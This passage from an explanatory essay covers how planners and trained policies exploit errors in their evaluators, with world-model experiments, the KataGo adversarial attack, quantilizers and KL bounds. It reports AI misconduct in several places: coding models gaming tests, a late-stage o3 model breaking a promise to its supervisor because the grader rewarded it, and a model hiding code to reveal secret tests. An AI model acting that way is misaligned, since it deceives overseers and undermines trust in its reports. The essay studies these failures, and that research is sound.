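As with the optimizer's curse, picking sequences for a low ĉ favors those whose true cost ĉ greatly underestimates. This matters more in later rounds, when the remaining sequences have similar true costs and errors account for more of the differences in ĉ. Each new bell curve also moves towards the sequences picked in the last round, so the program can find sequences with much larger errors than any in its first 300 samples.

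Ordinary training does little to stop the search from exploiting the model's errors. It makes the model accurate on average for the recorded behavior, but the search concentrates on sequences the model overrates. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, point out that this problem doesn't depend on a particular search method.

### Cheating in a learned game

In a 2018 paper, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 plays of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a controller that survived as long as possible in the model, which stood in for the game. In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

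The controller had 1,088 adjustable numbers and did little more than multiply its inputs by them, so it hardly had room for a goal such as fooling the model. The algorithm had simply kept the controllers that scored well. (It was selecting among policies rather than plans, but the selection works in the same way.)

Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game harder to exploit by adding randomness, which they controlled with a setting called temperature. The scores below are average survival times, out of a maximum of 2,100 steps. A player moving at random survives about 210 steps in the real game.

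| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so that row shows a useless training game rather than an exploit. The other rows still show that high scores in the model poorly predicted scores in the real game. Too much randomness also hurts training, because the simulated game becomes too hard to learn from.

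### Penalizing what the model doesn't know

Later researchers tried to make planners distrust predictions that the data doesn't support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, for agents that have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r for taking action a in situation s with a lower one:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

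Here u is the model's uncertainty and λ sets how heavily it counts. Researchers usually estimate u by training several models on the same recordings and measuring how much their predictions disagree. If the predicted score is 10 points for a strange plan, with an uncertainty of 8, and 6 points for a familiar one, with an uncertainty of 1, an agent with λ = 1 will choose the familiar plan. This resembles Smith and Winkler's remedy of discounting unreliable estimates.

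Penalizing disagreement among models fails if the models all make the same mistake. In one test by Tian and colleagues, this penalty, applied to five models, raised the planner's success rate from 39 to 61 percent. Correcting errors in the training data raised it to 82 percent. Models trained on the same faulty data tend to share its faults, so they may not disagree where they are wrong.

Pessimism also has a drawback that matters for novel problems. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic agent avoids poorly documented options even if they are good. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data show that one pays out half the time and contain nothing about the other. With a large enough penalty, the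 agent always plays the known machine, even if the other pays out every time. An agent without the penalty tries the unknown machine and switches to it if it is better, but does slightly worse if the unknown machine is bad.

Ni and colleagues built a larger system on this idea. It trains an agent to cope with any of several plausible world models and uses uncertainty to decide when to stop simulating. On 33 sets of recordings, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven of them.

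They also found that imagining further ahead reduced overestimation. The stored values that agents use for steps beyond the simulation are often too high, and longer simulations give these values less weight. If each step counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, the stored value has a weight of 0.95 after five simulated steps but less than 0.01 after 500. So a longer plan doesn't always give a planner more errors to exploit, if the world model stays accurate enough over the extra steps.

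*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training reasoning models more conservatively on fixed data can make them exploit their reward more when they later learn from new attempts.

### When planning longer makes plans worse

Experiments in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much planners exploit their world models. The paper studied planners that improve one action sequence step by step, each time calculating which small change to the actions would most reduce the predicted distance to the goal. In a maze task, the predicted distance kept shrinking but the true distance did not. The cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap in the same maze, so it seemed fairly safe from this kind of exploitation.

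Tian and colleagues found that a planner's evaluation step doesn't always become something to exploit. It did in a task called Wall, though, where the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The plan solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, but only 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept improving. In round 10, about 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two sequences carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44 percent did.

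The cause was a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far actions would move the agent. Its average accuracy looked normal, but the search exploited the inconsistency by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the planner succeeded 82 percent of the time.

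They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. For each, they took the problems that a plan from any round had solved and counted how many the final plan failed. In seven combinations the final plan failed 14 to 68 percent of these problems, and in the other six at most 8 percent. This measure somewhat overstates the damage, because it compares the final plan with the best of all the rounds, and even a plan that fluctuated at random would lose some problems. The fall from 56 to 39 percent isn't overstated in this way. On two other tasks that they followed round by round, success dropped only three or four percentage points from its peak.

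Selection can therefore produce exploitation without any goal of scoring highly. In Wall, the fault was in the world model rather than the distance calculation, but the planner still chose the plan because its score was wrong. The six sound combinations show that an evaluation step isn't automatically exploited.

### Does an agent with good values need the same protection?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had argued along these lines in the discussion of Turner's essay. Turner's diamond agent keeps changing its plan to raise the output of its own evaluator. Shah asked for a definition of "grader-optimizer" that excluded this agent, included AIs that seek human approval, and gave reason to expect disaster only with the AIs it included. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about where the line lay, and said this was why he had relied on examples.

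Shah then compared what each design would need to be safe. One apparent advantage of a values-driven agent is that its evaluator can see the reasoning behind a plan. If the plan is to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, a grader who sees only the finished plan may not know what the DNA is for, but the agent that thought of it probably does. Shah agreed, but replied that a good grader would also see all the reasoning that led to the plan, or even the AI's whole training history.

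He also thought that developers would need this access to train a values-driven agent. If the AI holds up a picture of diamonds to its camera and the developers reward it by mistake, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. People have to judge accurately what an agent's plans do, whether they are grading the plans of a finished agent or rewarding an agent in training.

In another of Shah's examples, an agent that really values diamonds finds a way to save energy by making them slightly impure. Even a tiny saving is worth a lot across a huge fleet of factories, so the agent thinks hard about how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency is then also a search for weak points in its concept of a diamond, and it has to defend that concept much as a grader would have to defend itself.

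In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner answers that an agent's values direct its search and are not the target of it. An agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid plans that its values would wrongly favor, because such plans would bring it less of what it values. Turner also argues that the two designs would produce different plans. An agent trained to get high grades will have learned tricks for getting them, and might well propose studying how the grader works. An agent trained to make diamonds would have little reason to think of this.

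Another commenter defended Turner by arguing that developers have more to get right with a grader-optimizer. They must instill the goal of high grades and also build a grader that the agent can't exploit, whereas a values-driven agent only needs the right goal. Shah replied that instilling the right goal and building such a grader both depend on judging plans accurately, so developers who could do the first would have most of what they needed for the second. He conceded that this argument was loose, since judgment that is 80 percent of the way there might be enough to instill values, while a grader might need 99 percent. The commenter agreed that the better design wasn't obvious but still favored the values-driven one.

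The world-model experiments support Shah on one point, that a planner can need protection even if it doesn't aim at its score. The cross-entropy method needed it, and that method works much like Turner's diamond agent, proposing changes, predicting their consequences and keeping what looks best. Turner's answer requires the agent to recognize plans that would mislead it, which may be difficult. Tian and colleagues tried to tell failing plans from successful ones using only the model's predictions, and the best method scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, their planners couldn't reflect on their own planning, so the result doesn't show that a more capable agent would miss the same signs.

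Checking more than the predicted outcome helped. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two successive views, how much action it would take to get from one to the other. If a plan called for a large push but the predicted views showed a small movement, the plan scored worse. This check raised success in Wall from 39 to 76 percent. It is much simpler than reading an agent's reasoning, but it similarly compares how a plan is supposed to work with its predicted result. Because the check is part of the score, the search can also find plans that exploit it. With 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell to 65 percent.

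### When an evaluation step gets exploited

A planner can exploit its evaluation step only if that step has an error worth finding. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions in the Wall data, the final plan failed on 5 percent of the problems that an earlier round had solved, down from 52 percent. The planner and the amount of search stayed the same.

Comparing many candidates makes the search more likely to find such an error, but how the planner uses them matters more than the number. In Wall, tripling the candidates per round raised success slightly, to 45 percent. Doubling the rounds instead reduced it to 28 percent, even though this took fewer candidates in total. Extra rounds let the search build on errors it has already found. A strong optimizer can go wrong with few candidates, as the step-by-step planner did in the maze.

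Plans far from the training data are riskier, but a planner can't avoid them just by ruling out unusual actions. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the recordings. In Wall, this reduced the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose from 52 to 37 percent. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16 percent, because nearly all the actions were already in range and the model was wrong about how they combined.

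Training on the planner's own mistakes may not be enough either. Agrawal and colleagues ran their planner's sequences in a simulator and retrained the world model on the true results. This raised success in the maze from 68 to 88 percent but made no difference in two other tasks. Retraining the model instead on recordings altered slightly to increase its errors as much as possible raised success to 98 percent in the maze and improved it in all six simulated tasks. The researchers think this smoothed out misleading bumps in the predicted costs, which more data alone had left in place.

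An agent can limit the damage by seeing where its actions lead and replanning from there. In the standard version of Wall, the planner stops after 10 rounds of search, and the agent can make a new plan from wherever the old one leaves it. The first plan solved 54 percent of the problems, and a second raised this to 88 percent. Replanning helped less with the cube, raising success from 64 to 70 percent.

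Exploitation is more likely in novel, long-horizon problems because novelty takes the world model further from its training data and a long horizon delays the feedback that would expose a wrong prediction. Replanning also works only if the first mistake is recoverable. A robot on the wrong side of a wall can turn round and look for the door, but once Maria has dropped the wardrobe down the stairwell, replanning can't undo the damage.

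## Does a policy inherit the errors of the evaluator it was trained on?

A policy that doesn't score plans has no evaluation step to exploit when it acts. But most capable policies learned from an evaluator's scores, or from searches that used them, so they may have inherited the evaluator's mistakes. Which mistakes a policy inherits depends on what its training covered and what it learned from that training.

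### Three apprentices

Suppose a moving firm trains apprentices and scores each job by how many boxes leave the flat per hour. The score is flawed because a box left on the landing counts as much as one in the van. An apprentice can score 20 an hour by carrying boxes to the van, or 60 by leaving them on the landing.

Suppose for simplicity that each round of training multiplies the probability of each method by its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The first apprentice trains in flats with landings and starts out using the landing 1 percent of the time. His odds of using it triple with every round, so he uses it 71 percent of the time after five rounds and 99.8 percent after ten. The exploit is now a habit, and he will use it in the next building without scoring any methods first.

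The second apprentice trains only in bungalows, which have no landing. Every job earns 20 points an hour, so training never changes his 1 percent tendency to leave boxes on the landing. If the firm sends him to a third-floor flat, he will almost certainly carry the boxes to the van. An agent using direct search with the same flawed score would leave them on the landing the first time it worked there.

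The third apprentice also trains in bungalows, but he has worked out what the firm counts and aims for that. His jobs look like the second apprentice's and earn the same scores. On his first job in a third-floor flat, he fills the landing with boxes. Keeping the flaw out of training therefore keeps apprentices from forming the habit, but it doesn't stop one who is pursuing the score.

The firm can tell the first apprentice from the third by announcing that from now on it will count only boxes in the van:

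| What the apprentice learned | Uses the landing in a new building | Uses it after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of using the landing | 99.8 percent of the time | 99.8 percent, until retrained |
| A habit of carrying boxes to the van | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| To work out what the firm counts | Nearly always | Almost never |

Biologists describe the spread of a trait under selection with the Price equation. In its simplest form, it is:

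change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the attempt's score. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if attempts with the trait tend to score higher. The first apprentice's use of the landing rises from 1 to 2.9 percent in the first round. The covariance is zero in the bungalows because no attempt involves a landing.

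*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives this equation for reinforcement learning and finds that its estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. The paper focuses on traits that spread even though the reward doesn't target them. For example, if apprentices who use the landing also tend to skip the courtesy call to the neighbors, the skipped calls will spread too. So a policy trained on a flawed score can inherit other traits along with the exploit.

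### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary wins by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing Go well. In its best-known attack, called *cyclic*, it gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo fails to defend. Human experts learned to carry out this attack without a computer's help.

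*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary's training targeted KataGo's weaknesses, and KataGo's games against itself had apparently given it too little training in handling rings of stones. The attack also worked on two other superhuman programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, without further training. Programs trained in similar ways can therefore share an error, so checking one against another may not reveal it.

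The fault could lie in KataGo's policy, which might never propose the saving move, or in its value estimate, which might rate the doomed position as safe. Extra search helps to distinguish these causes because AlphaZero's search formula, given earlier, adds a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the policy gives the saving move a probability of one in a thousand, and c is again 1.5. After ten million visits, the bonus for an untried move with that probability is 4.7. Values differ by at most 2, so the search must try the move. If the value estimate then rates it 0.5 below the favorite, the search will drop it after about nine visits.

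KataGo uses a variant of this formula, so the figures are only a guide. FAR.AI's essay reports that search made the attack harder but didn't stop it, even at ten million visits per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. If the value estimates were sound, that much search should have corrected a bad policy in most positions, which suggests that the value estimates are wrong too. The policy may still contribute by steering the search away from the capture in lines many moves deep, where each position gets few visits. KataGo's policy is trained on the results of searches that use its value estimates, so errors in those estimates can also lead the policy to favor the wrong moves.

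In these games, an opponent, not KataGo, exploits the errors in KataGo's evaluator. The result is still relevant to Turner and Baker's critique, which depends on evaluators having ruinous errors that an optimizer can reach. KataGo judges most positions better than any human, but a much weaker player found such an error by training against it.

Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against the attack were still vulnerable to it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were again cyclic. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the examples without learning what makes a ring unsafe in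 general. In the robot task called Wall, by contrast, correcting the recorded positions removed most of the exploitation, because the researchers knew which mistake in the data had caused it.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be a favorable case, with narrow rules and programs that are extremely strong on average. When a policy trains on an evaluator's scores, the training itself acts as an adversary, even for a task like moving house, where no opponent spends months studying Maria's weaknesses. In an essay, FAR.AI points out that such an adversary may be a fairly stupid process, such as gradient descent, rather than a clever agent. It subjectively rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned evaluator and low to medium for imitating human examples, where training doesn't reward a policy for fooling anyone. It adds that imitation reaches only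 about human performance.

### Cheating that carries over

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often engage in *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that just returns the tests' expected answers. This may be a habit tied to one kind of test, or the model may have learned something more general.

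*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) offers evidence that different reward hacks have something in common. The researchers found patterns in a model's activations that could be used to reduce cheating on coding tasks. After they adjusted the strength of the method on 91 other examples, the same patterns also sharply reduced cheating on 309 tasks in ordinary language. If every hack were a separate habit, patterns found in coding should have little effect on other tasks. Steering models towards hacking also made them less honest, while steering them away made them more honest, but by less. The shared element could be an idea of what the grader wants, but it could equally be a general readiness to cut corners. Telling these apart requires changing what the grader counts and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

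### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures reward-seeking in language models, defined as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has only learned actions that happen to earn reward doesn't count as reward-seeking.

The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. Let R be the share of programs in which a copy mostly uses double quotation marks. The measure is then:

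gap = R(grader prefers double, leadership single) − R(grader prefers single, leadership double)

A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. The documents need to set the two against each other, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shares it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model may recognize that as a test. (For the actual results they converted the shares to log odds, so that habits which were already very common or very rare could be compared with others.)

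The method was first tried on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified which of these each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

They then applied it to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law at later stages. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership instead, the gap changed much less over the run, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to anything it read. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

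In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

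In each condition, the documents gave leadership the opposite preference. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late model considers admitting that it can't complete the task. It predicts that the tests would fail and the grader would mark this as a failure, so it decides to make the promise and break it. The policy chooses much as evaluation-child does in Turner and Baker's parable, by comparing the grades it predicts for two plans. Premise 3 therefore holds for it again, with a learned model of the grader as the evaluator. In these experiments, though, the model only had to follow simple grader preferences, and nobody tested whether it would also search for the grader's mistakes.

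Some released models target the way they are graded. Højmark and colleagues describe a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked environments differently from others. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, which is causal evidence that it was using that representation.

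Learning to cheat can also make a model more sensitive to its grader. In a test with another feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that others had trained to hack its rewards. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. So the first form of inheritance may lead to the third, but the size of the effect varies widely between models.

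The o3 result may not hold for other models either. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The variety of tasks used in training may be one reason for such differences.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model. In each training environment, an attempt uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to that environment. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common. Both improve with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments.

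Suppose training allows 1,000 attempts in total, and each attempt gives practice at both a local skill and reasoning about reward. Practice at a local skill helps only in the same environment, while practice at reasoning about reward also helps a tenth as much in every other environment. With one environment, each approach gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. If the attempts are split evenly across a hundred environments, each local skill gets 10 attempts' worth, while reasoning about reward gets 10 from the same environment and 99 from the others, or 109 in total.

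In the toy model, reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts out more effective or improves faster. With enough different environments, it can win even if it starts out very rare, provided it helps on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local skills do. One reader objected that the model ignores the effort of learning a skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well but has nothing to do with reward. The second objection limits the conclusion, because varied training should favor general methods of every kind, including those that developers want.

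Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups have since developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it on several training setups. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training will favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

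If this is right, it is a problem for the claim that policies are a safe alternative to search. A policy trained on a narrow range of tasks is unlikely to solve a problem unlike any it was trained on. Developers can make it more general by training it on many kinds of tasks, but that variety may also teach it to work out what its grader rewards, which would make it harder to trust.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

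Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may have nothing to do with reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may come to want pizza rather than reward.

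The essay covers methods that strengthen rewarded actions without planning through a world model, so it doesn't apply to AlphaZero. Critics reply that even these methods can train a network that plans internally, and that such a network might aim at reward. Turner has also given up one of his original arguments, that an agent would form its values before it knew what reward was, because a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

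Reward hacking by itself doesn't refute Turner. The first apprentice hacks his score on every job without thinking about it, and Turner has stressed that finding an unintended way to pass a test differs from valuing the reward signal. The results of Højmark and colleagues are harder to reconcile with his view. When the late o3 model had learned that its grader rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time, which meant giving up the task. A reward optimizer, as Turner defines it, would make the same choice.

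It was only one kind of choice, however, and documents about honesty may make any model more honest. The model also didn't try to tamper with the reward itself, and Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't lead a system to do so. The method doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favor equally.

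Turner is still right that reward doesn't have to become a policy's goal, and the Olmo result is consistent with that. But developers can no longer assume that it won't. They may also find the tendency to pursue reward hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns as much reward as one that pursues the goals its developers intended. If training includes only situations where the two models behave the same way, it can't penalize the first without also penalizing the second.

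## How much do narrow search and good proposals limit the damage?

A developer who can't remove every error from an evaluator can still limit how hard an agent selects for high scores. The man with five ideas for a day with his brother does this without trying, because he compares few plans and thinks of ordinary ones. Both protections can be described mathematically, so we can say how strong they are and when they fail.

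### How far selection shifts an agent's choices

Let p(x) be the probability that an agent proposes plan x, and r(x) the probability that it ends up choosing x. The usual measure of how far selection moves the agent away from its proposals is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ r(x) ln( r(x) / p(x) )

KL is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. An agent that always acts on its first proposal has a KL of zero. If it chooses only from the best tenth of its proposals, each of those becomes ten times as likely, and the KL is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

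Now suppose the agent draws n independent proposals and takes the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. Let u be the share of all possible proposals that score below the chosen one. For u to fall below some level, all n proposals must fall below it, so u has a density of n · u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single proposal. The KL is the average of ln( n · u^(n−1) ) over the agent's choices. Since ln u averages −1/n, this comes to:

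KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That is about 0.8 nats for 5 proposals, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It grows slowly because comparing ten times as many proposals makes the very best ones only about ten times as likely to be chosen, which adds roughly 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If an agent can think of just two plans, both equally likely, its KL never exceeds 0.69 nats however many times it proposes them. The formula is nearly exact when the same plan rarely comes up twice.

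Best-of-n also has a stricter limit, which matters more for safety. The agent can only choose a plan that is among its n proposals, so its probability of choosing plan x is at most n · p(x). Suppose one proposal in a billion is a disastrous plan that would fool the evaluator. An agent that compares five proposals will choose such a plan at most once in 200 million decisions, and one that compares a thousand will do so at most once in a million. A low KL alone doesn't guarantee this protection, because a different selection rule could have the same KL as best-of-1,000 (5.9 nats) and choose a disastrous plan nearly a third of the time.

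### Trading score against closeness

A planner can also weigh scores directly against closeness to its proposals, by maximizing its expected score minus β times the KL. As Beirami and colleagues note, the best solution is:

r(x) proportional to p(x) · e^(score(x)/β)

β is the number of points of expected score that the planner must gain to justify one more nat. The tilted distribution in the debate over sampling and maximization had β = 1. When β is very high, the planner acts almost as if it had no evaluator, and as β approaches zero, it approaches argmax.

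Raising β from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of choosing a one-in-a-billion plan that scores 30 points too high from more than 99.9 percent to about 0.3 percent. But it also reduces the advantage of plans that deserve their scores. A plan that is really 3 points better becomes 20 times as likely relative to the rest when β is 1, but only 4.5 times as likely when β is 2. And no fixed β protects against errors of unlimited size. When β is 2, the misleading plan is again chosen more than 99.9 percent of the time if its score is 60 points too high.

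Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical because it requires summing over every possible plan. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a practical version called *soft best-of-n*, which draws n proposals and picks one with probability proportional to e^(score/β). The limit of n · p(x) still applies, since the chosen plan has to be among the n.

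### Choosing at random from the top

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule designed around such a limit. A *quantilizer* ranks possible actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

The proof of its safety bound is short. Inside the top fraction, the quantilizer makes every plan 1/q times as likely as it was, and it never picks a plan outside. So r(x) is at most p(x)/q for every plan. Let h(x) be the harm a plan does, which may be zero but not negative. Then:

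Σ r(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(x) h(x)

If Maria's ordinary moving plans break $20 worth of belongings on average, a quantilizer choosing from the best tenth of them will break at most $200 worth on average. The bound holds whatever form the harm takes and however wrong the evaluator is. Best-of-10 can also multiply average harm by up to ten, but the quantilizer scores higher on average. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the quantilizer averages 1.75 and best-of-10 averages 1.54. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing is optimal among rules that limit harm in this way.

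How much the bound limits the damage depends on the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human behavior as the base: people who write down a goal may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI adds that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task over to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under its base distribution.

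Long plans weaken the bound badly. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and one reason is that the bounds for each step multiply. If an agent quantilizes each of twenty steps separately with q at 0.1, each step contributes a factor of 10, so the whole plan is only guaranteed to do at most 10^20 times the usual harm. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then its proposals have to include whole plans that work. If only one in a million does, the agent needs a q of around one in a million to choose one reliably, and the bound becomes a million times the usual harm. That may be a realistic figure for a really new problem.

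### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse leaves the search as it is and corrects the scores. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where one starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how good options are before anyone scores them. Suppose true values have a mean of m and a variance of V, the errors average zero and have a variance of E, and both follow independent normal distributions. Then a plan with a score of s has an expected true value of:

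m + (s − m) · V / (V + E)

If errors vary as much as true values do, the planner should halve any apparent advantage. This removes the curse because the corrected figure is the average true value of plans with that score, so the plan with the highest figure does as well as predicted, on average. When every plan is equally uncertain, however, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the planner picks the same plan with a lower estimate of its value.

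The correction changes decisions when some scores are less reliable than others, but the planner has to know which ones. Suppose the true values of Maria's plans have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A familiar plan scores 2 and a strange one scores 4. She assumes an error variance of 1 for both, corrects the scores to 1 and 2, and picks the strange plan. If the error variance for strange plans is really 9, that plan's expected value is only 0.4, below the familiar plan's 1. The more strange plans she considers, the more likely she is to find one that still beats the familiar plan after her correction, so her mistaken prior about the errors brings back the curse.

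Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They point out that if all errors were of this kind, a higher score would always mean a higher true value on average. In their experiments, true value eventually fell as the score kept rising, so some other kind of error must have been involved.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

Very large errors may be much more common than a normal distribution implies. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A plan with an extraordinary score is usually quite good and somewhat overrated if errors are thin-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, it is usually an ordinary plan whose score contains one enormous error.

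Suppose true values have a standard normal distribution and the errors have a variance of 3. If the errors are also normal, a plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of 2.5, and a plan that scores 100 has an expected true value of 25. If the errors instead follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavy tails, those expected values fall to about 0.4 and 0.04. A Bayesian who assumes the right variance for the errors but the wrong shape for their distribution will be most mistaken about the plans that score highest.

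*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if heavy-tailed errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting policy and no more true value than it started with. The policy only has to produce, on rare occasions, an output whose score is far above its true value. In a heavy tail, such outputs are already likely enough that making them slightly more likely adds almost no KL divergence. If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

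Kwa and colleagues also tested two models that score text and found results consistent with thin tails. A search program found some high-scoring strings of tokens, but a language model would almost never write them. Producing the best one 1 percent of the time would take more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. The researchers caution that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and that heavy tails are common in the real world. Turner and Baker's runes are an extreme example of the kind of error that a heavy tail allows.

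Rare but large scoring errors are enough to make a wide search worse than a narrow one. Suppose true values and scoring errors each follow a standard normal distribution, except that one proposal in 10,000 scores higher than every ordinary plan but has a true value of −10.

| Plans compared | Chance of meeting a misleading plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 percent | 1.08 |
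| 100 | 1 percent | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 percent | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 63 percent | −5.32 |

The planner does best when it searches about 200 plans. If better proposals make misleading plans a hundred times rarer, it does best with roughly 14,000, and the average value of the plan it chooses rises from 1.7 to 2.6. Good proposals therefore make a wider search worthwhile, as well as substituting for it.

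Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and many similar methods, true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer therefore has at most one turning point to find, but the paper's method for finding it needs examples with known true values, which nobody has for a kind of plan that hasn't been tried.

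### The best translation is no translation

Machine translation is an extreme case because researchers managed to find the true argmax, the most probable translation under the model. A translation model gives every possible translation a probability. Programs usually look for a probable translation with *beam search*, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable partial translations, for instance the top ten.

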